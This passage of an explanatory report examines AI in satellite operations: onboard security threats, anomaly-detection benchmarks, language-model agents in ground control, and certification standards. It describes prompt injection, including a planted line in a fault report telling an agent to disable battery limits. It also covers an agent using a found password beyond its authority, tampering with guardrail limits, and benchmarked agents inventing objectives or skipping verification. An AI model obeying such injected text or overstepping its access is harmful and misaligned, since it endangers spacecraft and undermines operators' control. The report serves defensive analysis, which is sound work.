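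Both tests show that flight software can pass along a damaged result. They are weaker evidence that AI makes a satellite easier to break into, because in each case the attacker already had malware in place. A simple range check would also easily catch an error of 10²⁵, so a small, believable error would be more dangerous.

**False sensor readings.** *Silent Subversion* (2026) demonstrates a supply-chain attack in a NASA satellite simulator. A malicious program passed integration as normal flight software, then produced valid-looking telemetry in the name of a real onboard device. Protecting the radio link would not help, because the false data starts inside the satellite. The paper focuses mainly on the risk that operators will make a serious mistake as a result. Onboard software that acts on the same readings could make the mistake sooner.

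False readings can also defeat safety and security rules, because these rules rely on the state estimate. Thummala, Rice and Falco give the example of a rule that allows burns only within a certain orbital slot. An attacker who shifts the estimated position could make a forbidden burn look allowed.

An attacker who can predict a satellite's reactions may be able to do harm by provoking them, without taking control of the satellite. False readings could push it into safe mode so often that it never does its job. False trajectory data about another object could trigger avoidance burns. If each burn changed the satellite's velocity by 5 centimetres per second, and it had enough fuel for a total change of 50 metres per second, 1,000 false alarms would use all of it. Limiting the number of automatic burns would save fuel, but the satellite might then fail to respond to a real warning.

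Fixed rules are just as vulnerable as onboard AI to false readings and provoked responses. DART and Hitomi both acted on false data without any AI, and a published threshold is easier to exploit than a network's unpublished one. Misleading images and poisoned training data are more specific to AI. Neither requires a mistake in the code, so a programmer who reads every line may still miss them.

### How autonomy can help the defender

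Supporters of delegation argue that autonomy can also make a satellite harder to attack. Jamming does less harm to a satellite that can operate without ground contact, and operators who normally send only goals can lock the telecommands that act directly on the thrusters. An intruder in the control room could then request the wrong images but could not order a thruster burn.

The lock would need an exception for emergencies, and an attacker would look for it. An autonomous satellite still needs its link to receive software updates and, like Starlink's satellites, most collision warnings.

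Some security decisions have to be automatic in any case. Thummala, Rice and Falco give the example of a satellite that must turn towards a target within five minutes to photograph it. A command fails its security check, and operators have no time to investigate. The software can reject the command, obey it within tight limits, or switch to a more cautious mode and miss the picture. Engineers must decide beforehand which it will do. A genuine command that has been corrupted may look the same as a forged one, so any rule they choose will sometimes be wrong.

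### Detecting an attack on board

The simplest onboard detector compares the satellite's actions with the commands it received. If a reaction wheel speeds up and the command log contains no matching command, the cause is an attack or a fault. This check works only if an attacker can't edit the log or the wheel's readings.

In 2025, Abbasi and colleagues wrote that researchers still needed to develop intrusion detection that accounts for a spacecraft's physics and limited computing power. The closest method with measured performance detects only manipulated images, so it would not detect an intruder in the flight software. *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection for Deep Learning based Relative Pose Estimation* describes this method, which uses a second neural network to check images during an approach. It detected an average of 99.21% of the attacks on synthetic images and 96.29% on real images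 from a laboratory.

At the laboratory rate, the detector misses about one manipulated picture in 27. That may be acceptable, because an attack that lasts for many pictures gives the detector many chances to catch it. False alarms could be a bigger problem, and a detection rate doesn't measure them. If the detector wrongly flagged one clean picture in 1,000, it would have a 45% chance of raising at least one false alarm during a ten-minute approach with one picture a second. Requiring several alarms in a row would help, unless something like glare affected all of those pictures.

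Detection is also of little use unless the satellite can respond safely. The paper does not address how to correct the position estimate after the detector finds an attack, leaving that to later work. A satellite far from its target can retreat, but one a few metres away needs another sensor it can rely on.

Recovering a satellite from an attack can destroy evidence of the attack. ESA removed the Thales team's software from OPS-SAT by resetting the memory in which it ran. In a real attack, the same reset might erase the only record of how the intruder got in, leaving the satellite open to the same attack again. Abbasi and colleagues recommend designing satellites so that this evidence survives.

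### What the standard defences miss

An authenticated link is the most important defence against false telecommands. The operator and the satellite share a secret key. The ground software uses the key, the command and a counter to calculate a short code, which it sends with the command. The satellite repeats the calculation and rejects the command if the codes differ. The counter stops an attacker from successfully resending a recorded command. Encryption alone hides a command's content but doesn't reliably prove who sent it. One of the three satellites had this weakness.

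Authentication can't distinguish an operator from an intruder who is using the operator's computer. The KA-SAT attackers didn't need to forge anything once they were inside the management network. Operators could require a second person with a separate key to approve dangerous commands, but this would slow their response.

Secure boot protects the software that a satellite starts with. A small program in permanent memory checks the digital signature of the next program before running it, and each program then checks the one after it. A related method, measured boot, records what the satellite loaded so that operators can inspect it. Neither necessarily stops an attacker who exploits a flaw after the satellite has started. The Thales team, for example, worked entirely in temporary memory. Secure boot still helps to ensure that a restart after such an attack returns the satellite to clean software.

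The hardware behind these checks is hard to change after launch. Thummala, Rice and Falco point out that a satellite may fly for 15 years with the security chips it was built with, while methods of breaking them improve.

Operators can sign a neural network as they sign other software. *AI Integrity* (2026) recommends signing each saved version and checking its origin at every stage of development, to stop an attacker from swapping in a different network. But a signature only proves that a file is the one somebody approved, so a network that picked up a backdoor from its training data will still have a valid signature. *Agents of Chaos* likewise says that signatures and records of origin do not by themselves show that a model behaves safely.

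Separating the payload from the bus limits how far an intruder can get. A security analysis of Flying Laptop found no link between its payload and bus. On OPS-SAT, the main computer handled commands from the payload the same way as commands from a protected radio, so anyone who took over the payload computer could send critical commands to the bus.

Onboard AI makes this separation harder to keep. The powerful processors that large networks need are often part of the payload, and a network running there can't point the satellite unless the bus accepts its requests. JPL's Dynamic Targeting needs this kind of access. A sensible compromise is to let the payload request only a pointing direction within a permitted range, and to let the bus refuse. Engineers should be more reluctant to let the payload request thruster firings.

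Published guidance can help teams choose defences. The Aerospace Corporation maintains SPARTA, a catalogue of ways to attack spacecraft and countermeasures against them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published an introduction to cybersecurity for commercial satellites in 2023. Thummala, Sharma and colleagues complained in 2024 that SPARTA covered poisoned training data only briefly and neglected misleading images, and that the NIST document did not mention attacks on machine learning at all. The guidance may have improved since then. Teams also can't learn from a catalogue whether their own defences work. They need an exercise like the one on OPS-SAT to test them.

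### A guardrail on a compromised computer

A guardrail seems well suited to security because it checks a command's effect, regardless of who sent it. It would block a dangerous thruster burn from a hijacked control room as readily as one from a badly trained neural network. But this works only if the attacker can't also change the guardrail.

If the guardrail runs on the same computer as the AI, an attacker who controls that computer may be able to switch it off, bypass it or give it false data. Changing one stored number could be enough to make the guardrail allow a collision. In the earlier docking example, a satellite 100 metres from another had to stay at least 20 metres away and could brake at 0.01 metres per second squared. If an attacker changed the stored braking figure to 0.1, the guardrail would allow a closing speed of 4 metres per second, and the satellite would need 800 metres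 to stop. The guardrail would report no violation, because its program would still be running correctly.

A stronger design runs the guardrail on its own small processor, placed between the main computer and the thrusters. The main computer can't write to this processor's memory, and at least one sensor connects to the processor directly. The extra hardware adds expense, weight and power use, and it could fail and block a necessary burn.

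Operators could change the limits of InnoCube's Safety Cage by telecommand, so in principle an intruder with command access could have done so too. Permanent limits would prevent this, but a satellite changes during its life. Hitomi, for example, needed new thruster settings after it extended its boom. Operators could instead require a separate key to change the limits, and keep that key off the computers that send routine commands.

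Even a guardrail that has not been tampered with would not stop an attacker who stays within its limits. It would allow a satellite to photograph the wrong place, and it might allow small burns that gradually waste fuel. The Thales team's altered pictures would not have broken any physical limit.

### Attackers who use AI

AI can also help people attack satellites that have no AI onboard. The clearest change so far is that attackers can learn about space systems more quickly. In *An AI cyberattack could trigger a satellite apocalypse*, Pultarova quotes Andrzej Olchawa, a space-security engineer, who says that understanding a satellite's telemetry and telecommands once meant studying thousands of technical pages. A language model can now do much of that work for someone with little expertise.

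This weakens obscurity as a defence. It helps an attacker much less against a properly authenticated link, because the manuals don't contain the key. The attacker would need to steal the key or find a flaw in the software around it. Security researchers already use AI to find unknown flaws so that operators can fix them, and attackers can use it to find flaws too.

There is some evidence of state interest. In 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft disclosed that the Russian hacking group Fancy Bear had used language models to research satellite communications and radar. This research was not itself an attack, and Clémence Poirier, a researcher at ETH Zurich, told Pultarova that she knew of no AI-enabled cyberattack on a space system.

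Researchers at CR14, an Estonian cybersecurity centre, forecast that an AI-led attack could cause havoc in orbit in as little as two years. They fear that AI agents could hijack satellites and make them collide, but they give no probability. They know the methods well because they practise such attacks on simulated satellites, though success in simulation doesn't prove that an attack would work on a real satellite.

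A deliberate collision would also be harder than a hijacking. If two satellites have a combined radius of 5 metres and the uncertainty in their relative position is 200 metres, even a perfectly aimed pass has about a 1-in-3,200 chance of a hit. Better tracking would raise those odds, but the target might move out of the way. Disabling the hijacked satellite would be much easier, because an attacker would only have to drain its battery or waste its fuel.

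Defenders are at a disadvantage once either side finds a flaw. A company can repair an office computer in minutes, but Thummala, Rice and Falco calculate that a small satellite with a slow radio and ten minutes of daily contact can receive less than a megabyte a day. A complete software image of 30 megabytes would take about six weeks to upload, and a failed installation could leave the satellite unable to start. If AI shortens the time between finding a flaw and exploiting it from months to days, such a satellite will need defences that work before the flaw is repaired.

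## AI in ground control and the limits of human supervision

An AI system in a control room is easier to correct than one in orbit, but it may have access to every satellite in the fleet, so one mistake can quickly affect many of them. The danger depends largely on how much the system can do before a person or another program checks its work.

### Four grades of authority

An AI system on the ground can flag anomalies in telemetry, recommend a response, prepare commands for a person to approve, or send commands itself.

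Mission control software routinely flags problems, but most of it doesn't use machine learning. *Innovating Space Operations with AI* (Policella, Martinez and colleagues, 2025) describes a common method, in which the software compares each reading with a "soft" limit and a wider "hard" limit and alerts operators when the reading crosses one. The paper's project, which involves ESA and the German Aerospace Center (DLR), builds machine-learning tools to help with this work. In five years of stored data from the atomic clocks at two ESA ground stations, one prototype detected signs of several problems an average of a week before they occurred, including one problem that the clock team had missed at the time. Finding old problems in stored data is easier than predicting new ones, so the project plans to measure the tool's accuracy in shadow mode until engineers trust it.

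AI now makes recommendations on some working missions. According to *Conceptual Use and Architecture of LLM-Agents in Satellite Operations* (Campanelli and Hiebl, 2025), ESA has deployed a language-model "anomaly assistant" that helps flight controllers compare telemetry with past cases. The paper doesn't report how often the assistant's advice is right.

The evidence for AI that prepares commands comes mainly from simulators. *Maintenance lifecycle of mission control applications* (Vicente, Silva and colleagues, 2025) describes agents the team built at EUMETSAT, which runs Europe's weather satellites. The agents can operate mission control software and follow flight procedures on a simulated satellite. The team describes the work as a way to learn about the technology, not an attempt to produce software ready for use.

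Conventional programs already send commands without human approval. Charles Clancy of MITRE, a US research organisation, says that every major company automates some of its satellite operations, sometimes with code on the ground that sends instructions to the satellites (MITRE's *Wuhan University rule-breaking with AI-controlled satellite experiments*). Machine-learning systems have done this only in a few trials. *Empowering All-in-Loop Health Management of Spacecraft Power System in the Mega-Constellation Era* (2026) gives one reason. It presents a language model that helps manage satellite power systems, but limits it to the role of copilot because people can't transfer their responsibility to it.

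### ESA's test of anomaly detectors

*European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry* (Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues, 2024) provides a public test of learned anomaly detectors on real telemetry. Operations engineers and machine-learning specialists labeled the unusual events in data from three ESA missions. The benchmark excludes the third mission because its anomalies were few and trivial. The other two supplied 17.5 years of data, with more than 1.5 billion readings from 176 channels, each recording one quantity, such as a voltage.

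Many of the unusual events were harmless. The second mission had 31 anomalies and 613 rare but expected events, such as planned manoeuvres. A reset is an anomaly only if operators did not order it, so a detector may need a record of operators' commands as well as the satellite's measurements.

The main score combines precision, P, which is roughly the share of alarms that match a labelled event, with recall, R, the share of events that the detector finds:

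F0.5 = 1.25 × P × R / (0.25 × P + R)

A perfect detector scores 1. The formula gives precision more weight, so false alarms lower the score more than missed events do. Other scores measure whether the detector identifies the right channels, repeats its alarms and warns at the right time. The table shows the highest-scoring detector in each test.

| Test | Best detector | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
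|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission 1, six channels | Telemanom-ESA-Pruned | 0.999 | 0.424 | 0.786 |
| Mission 1, all channels | Telemanom-ESA-Pruned | 0.050 | 0.870 | 0.061 |
| Mission 2, eleven channels | Windowed iForest | 0.951 | 0.940 | 0.949 |
| Mission 2, all channels | GlobalSTD5 | 0.203 | 0.972 | 0.241 |

Telemanom is a neural network that forecasts the next readings and raises an alarm when the forecast is badly wrong. GlobalSTD5 simply flags values more than five standard deviations from the average, yet it beat the neural networks on the second mission's full data.

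With all channels included, only about one alarm in 20 matched an event on the first mission, and about one in five on the second. Even these figures overstate the detectors' accuracy, because they include alarms about planned manoeuvres as matches. None of the detectors could accurately identify the nine real anomalies in the second mission's test.

The small tests contained fewer events, so their scores aren't directly comparable with the others. But Telemanom also did much worse on the small sets after training on all channels. More channels give a detector more chances to raise a false alarm, and real satellites may have thousands. An error in one channel can also spread to others linked to it.

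These results are a starting point rather than the best AI can do. Kotowski and colleagues mostly used default settings, and they removed the channel names to protect the missions, so no detector could use knowledge of the satellite's physics.

### Why most alarms can be false

Because faults are rare, even a detector with a low false-alarm rate can have low precision, as the detectors in ESA's test did. Suppose that a satellite has 24 faults a year and a detector examines its telemetry in ten-minute blocks. There are 52,560 blocks in a year, so if each fault affects one block, the chance p that a given block contains a fault is about 1 in 2,200. Suppose also that the detector catches a share r of faults, 95%, and wrongly flags a share f of healthy blocks, 1%. The probability that an alarm is real is then

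r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p)) ≈ 4%

Over a year, the detector finds about 23 of the 24 faults and raises about 525 false alarms. An operator who investigates every alarm will find a real fault about 4% of the time. Detecting the remaining fault would hardly change this figure, but cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 30%.

One satellite that produces about 1.5 alarms a day is manageable, but a fleet of 100 would produce about 150 a day, of which six would be real. Checking all 150 at ten minutes each would take 25 hours of work a day.

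Requiring two suspicious blocks in a row before raising an alarm would cut false alarms to about five a year per satellite if false alarms in successive blocks were independent. The real improvement would be smaller, because an unusual manoeuvre or a badly calibrated sensor can disturb many blocks in a row. The requirement would also delay every genuine warning by ten minutes.

### The Wuhan experiment and later Chinese trials

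The best-known case of a learned system directing a satellite from the ground is an experiment at Wuhan University. The South China Morning Post's *China scientists carry out ‘rule-breaking’ AI experiment in space* reported in 2023 that researchers had given an AI system full control of a small satellite, Qimingxing 1, for 24 hours. The "student-made" satellite had been flying since February 2022 (Wuhan University's *Successful launch of China’s first “student-made” remote sensing satellite* (2022)).

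The researchers, led by Wang Mi, wanted to see what the AI would do on its own. It picked several places and ordered the satellite to look at them more closely. They included Osaka, a busy Japanese port, and Patna, home to an Indian regiment that fought Chinese troops in 2020. The South China Morning Post said nobody had explained the choices. Without the AI's inputs and scoring rule, outsiders can't tell whether military interest, a feature of the images or chance led to these choices.

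"Full control" appears to be an exaggeration. The AI controlled only the camera and couldn't change the satellite's orbit or course, according to BGR, a technology news site. BGR was retelling the newspaper's story, which relied on the team's own research paper, so neither report is independent confirmation. Clancy's comments for MITRE added context but didn't verify the experiment. Even if every detail is correct, the experiment was about choosing pictures, so it provides little evidence of whether an AI could safely handle a fault or a manoeuvre.

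Developers of more recent Chinese projects say they give AI wider authority, this time on board. On 24 July 2026, China launched Chenguang-1, which carries an AI model that its developer says can diagnose faults and predict failures (李 (2026), in *在轨验证“智驾”技术！中科天塔AI大模型随算力试验卫星出征太空*). Another satellite launched that day reportedly monitors its own health and plans its own tasks from user requests. Both accounts date from the launch and contain developers' claims but no flight results.

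The second satellite can also receive new models from the ground. Wang Jian, who heads the laboratory that built its model, said that a model trained today could be in space tomorrow, according to IT之家's *中国成功发射两颗AI卫星* (2026). That speed would be useful for an image classifier, but it would leave almost no time to test a model with authority over the satellite.

Two other Chinese demonstrations used satellites as computers, and the reports on them don't mention any AI authority over the satellites' operation. In January 2026, GuoXing Aerospace announced that a language model aboard its satellites had answered questions from Earth within two minutes (Xinhua, *China's tech firm deploys AI model in orbit*, 2026). In March, Xinhua's *China's tech trial links space computing with OpenClaw, humanoid robot* described an AI agent that used the same company's satellites to help control a robot on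 the ground.

### How language-model agents perform

Campanelli and Hiebl tested a language-model agent on a complete cycle from alarm to command. They connected it to a NASA satellite simulator, then cut the output of one solar panel by half. Ordinary rules, not the language model, triggered the alarm when the battery fell to 23.5 volts, below its limit of 24. An operator asked for a diagnosis, and the agent read the telemetry, searched the written procedures and suggested that a panel had degraded. When the operator asked for a remedy, the agent prepared a command to switch off nonessential equipment. It waited for the operator to click "Confirm", after which the battery began to drain more slowly.

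Campanelli and Hiebl show that the parts can work together in a single scenario, but leave success rates and diagnostic accuracy for later work. The procedures already covered the fault in that scenario.

The evidence on planning is better. *AstroAgentBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave five agent systems the same 35 problems, five in each of seven categories. The problems included scheduling observations or antenna time and designing a constellation. Each agent had two hours per problem to write its own planning program and submit a plan. A separate program, the verifier, then checked the plan's timing, geometry and use of resources, and scored its value. An invalid plan scored zero.

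| Language model in the agent | Valid plans out of 35 | Best category average | Worst category average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 35 | 72.91 | 61.92 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 35 | 73.36 | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 34 | 71.44 | 13.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26 | 76.50 | 12.25 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 23 | 37.54 | 0.00 |

In four categories, the top agent scored higher than the specialised planning programs that Wang and colleagues used for comparison. But on stereo imaging, which requires matching pictures of one place from different angles, it scored only 68.91, against 96.05 for the specialised programs.

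A valid plan could still be useless. Kimi K2.6 broke no rules in any of its 35 plans, but it scored 0.25 because its stereo pictures often failed to form usable pairs. Across all 175 runs, 12.6% ended with an invalid plan, and another 9.1% ended with a valid plan that scored zero, which a guardrail would have approved.

In 22.3% of runs, the agent saved a lasting piece of work before it had read the main instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes inferred the stereo task from the data files, invented an objective and optimised a plan for it. In one such run, its own check found no problems, but the official verifier rejected the plan. MiniMax M2.7 sometimes kept trusting a simulator it had written after the verifier's results contradicted it. The documentation also contributed to some failures because it was ambiguous about the sign of one angle, and real mission documents contain ambiguities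 too.

All the agents could run the verifier while they worked, but some didn't. Claude Opus 4.6 never used it on the five regional-coverage problems and averaged 21.22, compared with 72.08 for GPT-5.4, which used it every time. The models differed in other ways, so the verifier may not explain the whole gap. Still, an operator would be wise to require such a check.

Five problems per category is a small sample, and even 35 valid plans out of 35 are compatible with a failure rate of about 8%. Newer models may also do better. Based on their results, Wang and colleagues advise against relying directly on current agents in operations and call for expert review, certified planning software and human authority over decisions.

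Agents can also give a good answer too late. *ASTREA* (Mousist, 2025) describes a test on the International Space Station in which a language model supervised a learned temperature controller. At first, the model responded too slowly for the rapid heating and cooling of each orbit. The controller performed better with the model than without it only after Mousist matched the model's timing to the length of the orbit.

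### Hidden instructions, invented procedures and excess authority

A language model receives its instructions and its data as text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell them apart. An attacker can exploit this without a password for the control system by hiding an instruction in something a language-model agent will read, a method called prompt injection. For example, an attacker could add a line to a supplier's fault report saying that the standard remedy is to disable the battery limits. A person would probably question that line, but an agent might treat it as part of the procedure.

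Policella and colleagues found that ground-station engineers handle incidents through emails, chats, documents and several separate databases. An AI agent is more useful if it can search all of these, but an attacker could hide instructions for it in any source that outsiders can write to. Filters help, as do warnings in the agent's own instructions, but operators should assume that some hidden instructions will get through and limit what the agent can do if it follows them.

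Even without an attacker, an agent may invent a plausible command or a step that no procedure contains. To reduce this risk, Campanelli and Hiebl have their agent look up the relevant document before it answers, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The agent can still retrieve the wrong document or an old version of the right one. *AstroMemBench* (2026), a test of memory in spacecraft agents, treats the ability to tell valid instructions from superseded ones as necessary for these agents. Ordinary software can help by rejecting any step that doesn't match a current, approved procedure.

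The third risk is that an agent will take unauthorised actions to finish its task. An agent told to restore contact with a satellite might find an engineer's stored password and use it to change the radio settings. It could do this without any malicious aim if nobody had removed its access. Instructing an agent not to send commands is therefore a weak safeguard if its computer can still send them.

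Campanelli and Hiebl's agent has one tool for requesting confirmation and another for sending commands, and it is instructed to request confirmation before sending. A stronger safeguard would be for the sending tool to reject any command that an operator hasn't approved, which would work even if the agent didn't follow its instructions.

### What a supervisor has time to check

Human approval is the usual answer to these risks, but it works only if the person has the time, information and attention to say no. Suppose a team operates 50 satellites, each with four ten-minute passes a day. Those 200 passes add up to 2,000 minutes of contact, and a day has 1,440 minutes. On average, 1.4 satellites are in contact at any moment, so one person on duty can't give each pass full attention.

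The team could instead approve commands between passes, but the satellite's condition may change before a command reaches it. A plan to run a high-power instrument may be safe when the battery is 80% full and dangerous an orbit later, when it is 30% full. The team should therefore record the conditions each approval depends on, and software should recheck them just before sending the command.

When a command's safety depends on the state of the machine, neither a person nor an AI can judge it from its text alone. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (2026) tested this for industrial controllers by having four language models judge 15 pairs of cases. The two cases in each pair differed in the state of the machine. When the models saw only the command, each gave the same answer to both cases in at least 13 pairs. When they were also given the safety rules and the machine's state, one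 model gave the same answer in only two pairs, while another still did so in all 15. The first model's changed answers weren't necessarily correct, but the second model can't have been taking the state into account.

Repetition also makes reviewers less attentive. Suppose an agent proposes 200 commands a day and one of them is wrong. A reviewer who catches 90% of errors misses one every ten days on average. If months of good proposals make the reviewer careless and the rate falls to 30%, seven errors get through in the same period. A more accurate agent can make reviewers even less attentive, because they have little reason to look for errors they almost never see.

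Operators could measure how well reviewers catch errors by mixing deliberately wrong proposals with real ones, while making sure that the system can never send the wrong ones. If a reviewer catches only 12 of 20, the operator knows that approval is a weak safeguard and can reduce the number of approval requests. Automatic checks could handle low-risk commands, leaving reviewers more time for the few that could cause the loss of a satellite.

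Supervisors must also know what is controlling the satellite at any given moment, which might be a learned controller, a guardrail, a backup or a script that a colleague started. If an operator turns the satellite manually while an agent is still pursuing its old target, the agent may turn it back, and the operator may mistake this for a fault. Every change of control needs an explicit handover and must be clearly displayed.

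### The STARS interface

STARS, a US Air Force programme that developed guardrails for satellites, also designed an interface for the people who supervise them. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* describes a screen that offers the operator several paths, each from a network with different training. One path might save fuel and another might save time. The operator chooses a path or enters a manual plan, and can later override the network with scripted commands.

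The operator also sets the guardrail's limits, such as the minimum power, and can drag them into order of importance or switch some off. A timeline shows when the guardrail intervened and why. This could help an operator notice that a network has started to output dangerous commands, even though the satellite still looks safe. The team had hoped to let operators change the network's priorities during a mission, but the method wasn't mature enough.

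The team refined the interface with members of the US Space Force but did not measure whether it helps people detect errors or trust the system to the right degree, leaving that to future work. The interface's flexibility is also a risk, because an operator in a hurry could switch off the wrong limit. A useful study would give operators both good and bad plans and measure how many bad ones they reject, how long they take and whether they know which limits are active.

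### Checks between the agent and the antenna

Simulation can catch mistaken commands that look correct on the screen. Software loads the satellite's latest telemetry into a model of the satellite, runs the proposed command and compares the predicted battery charge, temperature and pointing with set limits. In Campanelli and Hiebl's scenario, the agent switched off equipment by giving the number of its switch. If it had given the number of the radio's switch by mistake, the command would still have been valid and a tired operator might not have noticed, but a simulator would have shown the radio losing power.

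The simulator must run independently of the agent, which should not be able to choose the simulator's starting data or skip the test. Its results are also limited by the accuracy of its model and telemetry, so a simulation that started from DART's incorrect position estimate would have repeated the error.

Two-person approval requires a second operator to authorise dangerous commands with separate credentials. It helps most when the two operators judge independently. If both read the same persuasive explanation from the agent, they may make the same mistake, so the second operator should look at the telemetry and the simulation before seeing the agent's reasoning.

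Some designs replace the two people with AI. In *PHOENIX* (2026), a proposed system for extending satellites' lives, a "safety agent" must validate every command and a "supervisor agent" must approve it. Both agents are versions of Llama 3.1 8B with different additional training, so they may miss the same errors. The model that gave the same answer to all 15 pairs in the industrial test was also an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The additional training may correct this weakness, but an operator would need evidence of that before treating the two agents as independent checks.

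Limited permissions are the most dependable protection against an agent that exceeds its instructions. The agent's account can let it read telemetry and draft commands, while a separate program holds the credentials for sending them. That program checks each draft against a list of permitted commands, confirms the approvals and limits how many it sends per hour. The agent might be allowed to switch off a camera without approval, but not to fire a thruster or change its own permissions. The program should also set an expiry time for each approval, so that the agent can't use an old one after the satellite's condition has changed.

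## Standards, assurance cases and liability

An operator who has tested a learned controller, its guardrail and its backup must still persuade a customer to accept the software and a regulator to license the satellite. After a collision, another government may ask who was at fault. The methods all three use to judge conventional software don't work well for neural networks.

### How engineers accept conventional software

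European projects first assess how much damage a failure could do. The severity of that damage sets the software's criticality category, from A (the most critical) to D. The table, adapted from ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024), shows the category for each level of severity.

| Severity | Examples | Category with no other safeguard | Category with a safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of life; a failure that spreads to other systems | A | B |
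| Critical | Loss of the mission | B | C |
| Major | Serious loss of performance | C | D |
| Minor | Slight loss of performance | D | D |

The safeguard can be hardware, a procedure for operators or other software. A software safeguard takes the higher category. Suppose a failure of attitude control would end a mission. A learned controller with no safeguard belongs in category B. If engineers add a conventional backup that can take over, the learned controller drops to C and the backup becomes B. The rules thus already favour delegation within limits, because the strictest requirements then apply to the conventional backup, which engineers can read.

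The category determines how much evidence the customer demands. The software standard that ECSS (2025) revised in April 2025 covers a program from its requirements to its maintenance in orbit. Each project adapts, or "tailors", the standard to its needs.

A typical requirement might be that the software cuts power to a reaction wheel within one second if its speed exceeds 6,000 revolutions per minute. A programmer writes a few lines of code for this, and a tester tries speeds just below and just above the limit. A record links the requirement, the code and the test, so a reviewer can confirm that every requirement has a test and every piece of code serves a requirement. For critical software, people who did not write the code also check it.

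Configuration control then freezes the exact version that passed testing. Anyone who wants to change it must justify the change, and engineers repeat the tests it affects. The board that rejected 18 changes to Remote Agent was exercising this kind of control.

### Where a neural network breaks the pattern

LeLaR's network has about 11,000 weights, judging by the size of its layers. No engineer chose any of them, and none corresponds to a requirement. A customer can still require the satellite to point within one degree of its target in two minutes, and engineers can test that. But if one turn in 500 takes too long, the team has no faulty line of code to correct. It has to change the training and produce a new network, which may fail on a different turn.

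Some tasks are also hard to specify. Engineers use a neural network to detect wildfires because nobody can list every arrangement of pixels that counts as one. ECSS includes this difficulty among seven challenges it takes from DEEL, a research group from the aviation, rail and car industries.

Probability is another of the seven. Aviation engineers aim for less than one catastrophe in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this through trials alone would take 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a catastrophe. For ordinary equipment, engineers can instead combine the failure rates of individual parts, but the weights of a neural network have no failure rates.

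Configuration control also has to cover the simulator, the scoring formula and the random numbers used in training, because the network's behaviour depends on them. A team that archives only the finished network may be unable to reproduce it or explain how a later version differs.

### What the European handbook recommends

ECSS concluded that its software-quality rules suit deterministic programs and that projects can't use them to qualify machine learning for critical work. Hedegaard's *Advancing the European Space Industry with AI* describes the ECSS handbook as a working group's attempt to collect the best available practice.

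The group recommends that engineers begin with a failure analysis that treats the network as a black box, which requires no understanding of its weights. The engineers consider what would happen if the network's output were missing, wrong or late, or if an input were outside its expected range. The analysis identifies which failures matter, but not how often they will happen.

For serious failures, ECSS recommends a "safety cage", a form of runtime assurance like the one on InnoCube. In one example, a network estimates a lunar lander's height to decide when to fire the engine. Firing too late destroys the lander, whereas an early firing wastes fuel. ECSS suggests running a conventional, less precise estimate alongside the network and giving it priority as the lander nears the ground.

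In a second example, one spacecraft approaches another. A network estimates the distance from camera images, and a Kalman filter calculates the range of values in which the estimate should fall. If the estimate is outside this range, the cage can raise an alarm. This check is useful, but a disagreement doesn't show whether the network or the filter is wrong. On Hitomi, the software rejected correct star tracker data in favor of its own wrong estimate.

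ECSS also advises "Do not mitigate ML with more ML". Pairing language-model agents, as PHOENIX does, would go against this advice. For category B software, ECSS recommends that the network and the cage share as little hardware as possible.

ECSS handbooks support ECSS standards, and a project has to follow a handbook only if its contract says so. This handbook also excludes category A software, so a network whose failure could be catastrophic is covered only if a separate safeguard brings it down to category B.

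ECSS tells projects to follow its ordinary software standards as far as possible and to omit activities that a network makes impossible. This is practical, but the omitted activities may be the ones that would have exposed a fault, so a customer should ask what replaced each of them.

The handbook's first issue, dated 15 November 2024, remained on ECSS's *Active Handbooks* list in August 2026. A binding standard may follow, since in October 2025 ECSS (2025) listed a standard on machine-learning software, ECSS-E-ST-40-02C, as in production or planned. An ESA project has worked towards such a standard by testing verification methods on telemetry anomalies, camera-based navigation and Earth observation.

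ECSS expects that better verification methods will eventually let some neural networks operate without a safety cage. This is unlikely to happen soon, because formal proofs still cover only small spacecraft problems.

### NASA's rules

NASA's software engineering requirements, unlike the European handbook, are mandatory for its own projects. They classify software mainly by use, with class A for spacecraft that carry people and class B for other spacecraft. Projects must trace requirements to tests and tests back to requirements, and NASA's independent verification centre examines software for its most important missions.

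The 2022 edition also requires tests of safety-critical code to cover every decision and show that each condition within it can change the outcome by itself. For the rule that cuts power to a wheel, this requirement forces engineers to test the cases that matter. A neural network's code, however, is mostly a loop that multiplies and adds, with perhaps one decision about whether a number is above zero. Engineers could meet the requirement with a few inputs and learn almost nothing about the 11,000 weights.

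NASA's rules therefore carry more authority than the European handbook but are less useful as a guide to testing a network. In 2024, ECSS wrote that ESA and other space agencies had not finished standards for qualifying AI and that each project had to define its own. Hobbs and colleagues' 2026 testing framework gives American teams more specific advice, but it is research guidance, not a NASA rule.

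Evidence about what teams do in practice is old. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 129 people, 110 of whom worked on autonomous systems or used a related modelling method. The researchers collected the answers in 2019, before several newer guidelines appeared, and are now repeating the survey.

### An assurance case for a learned controller

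An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe or secure for a stated use. It suits neural networks because it lets a team combine tests, analysis and safeguards, and requires the team to explain why the combination is enough.

The University of York developed a method for building such cases, called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). In its six stages, a team describes the system and its hazards, turns the hazards into requirements for the network, justifies the training data, justifies how it trained the network, verifies the network on data the developers did not use, and checks it inside the complete system. York wrote the method mainly for networks that learn from labelled examples. For reinforcement learning, a team has to justify its simulator and scoring formula instead of a dataset.

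York and the Scottish company Craft Prospect applied these ideas to a satellite that would detect wildfires and send alerts. The main danger was that people on the ground might not receive a warning. Murray Ireland, in *Improving the utilisation of satellites for data capture*, explains that nobody can test a satellite in fully representative conditions before launch and that training images are scarce. His team therefore connected flight hardware to a simulation of the orbit, the satellite's motion and the camera's view. He argues that a simulation can give engineers confidence in a system's safety if it is realistic enough. InnoCube turned more slowly than expected, which shows how hard it is to know beforehand whether a simulation is realistic enough.

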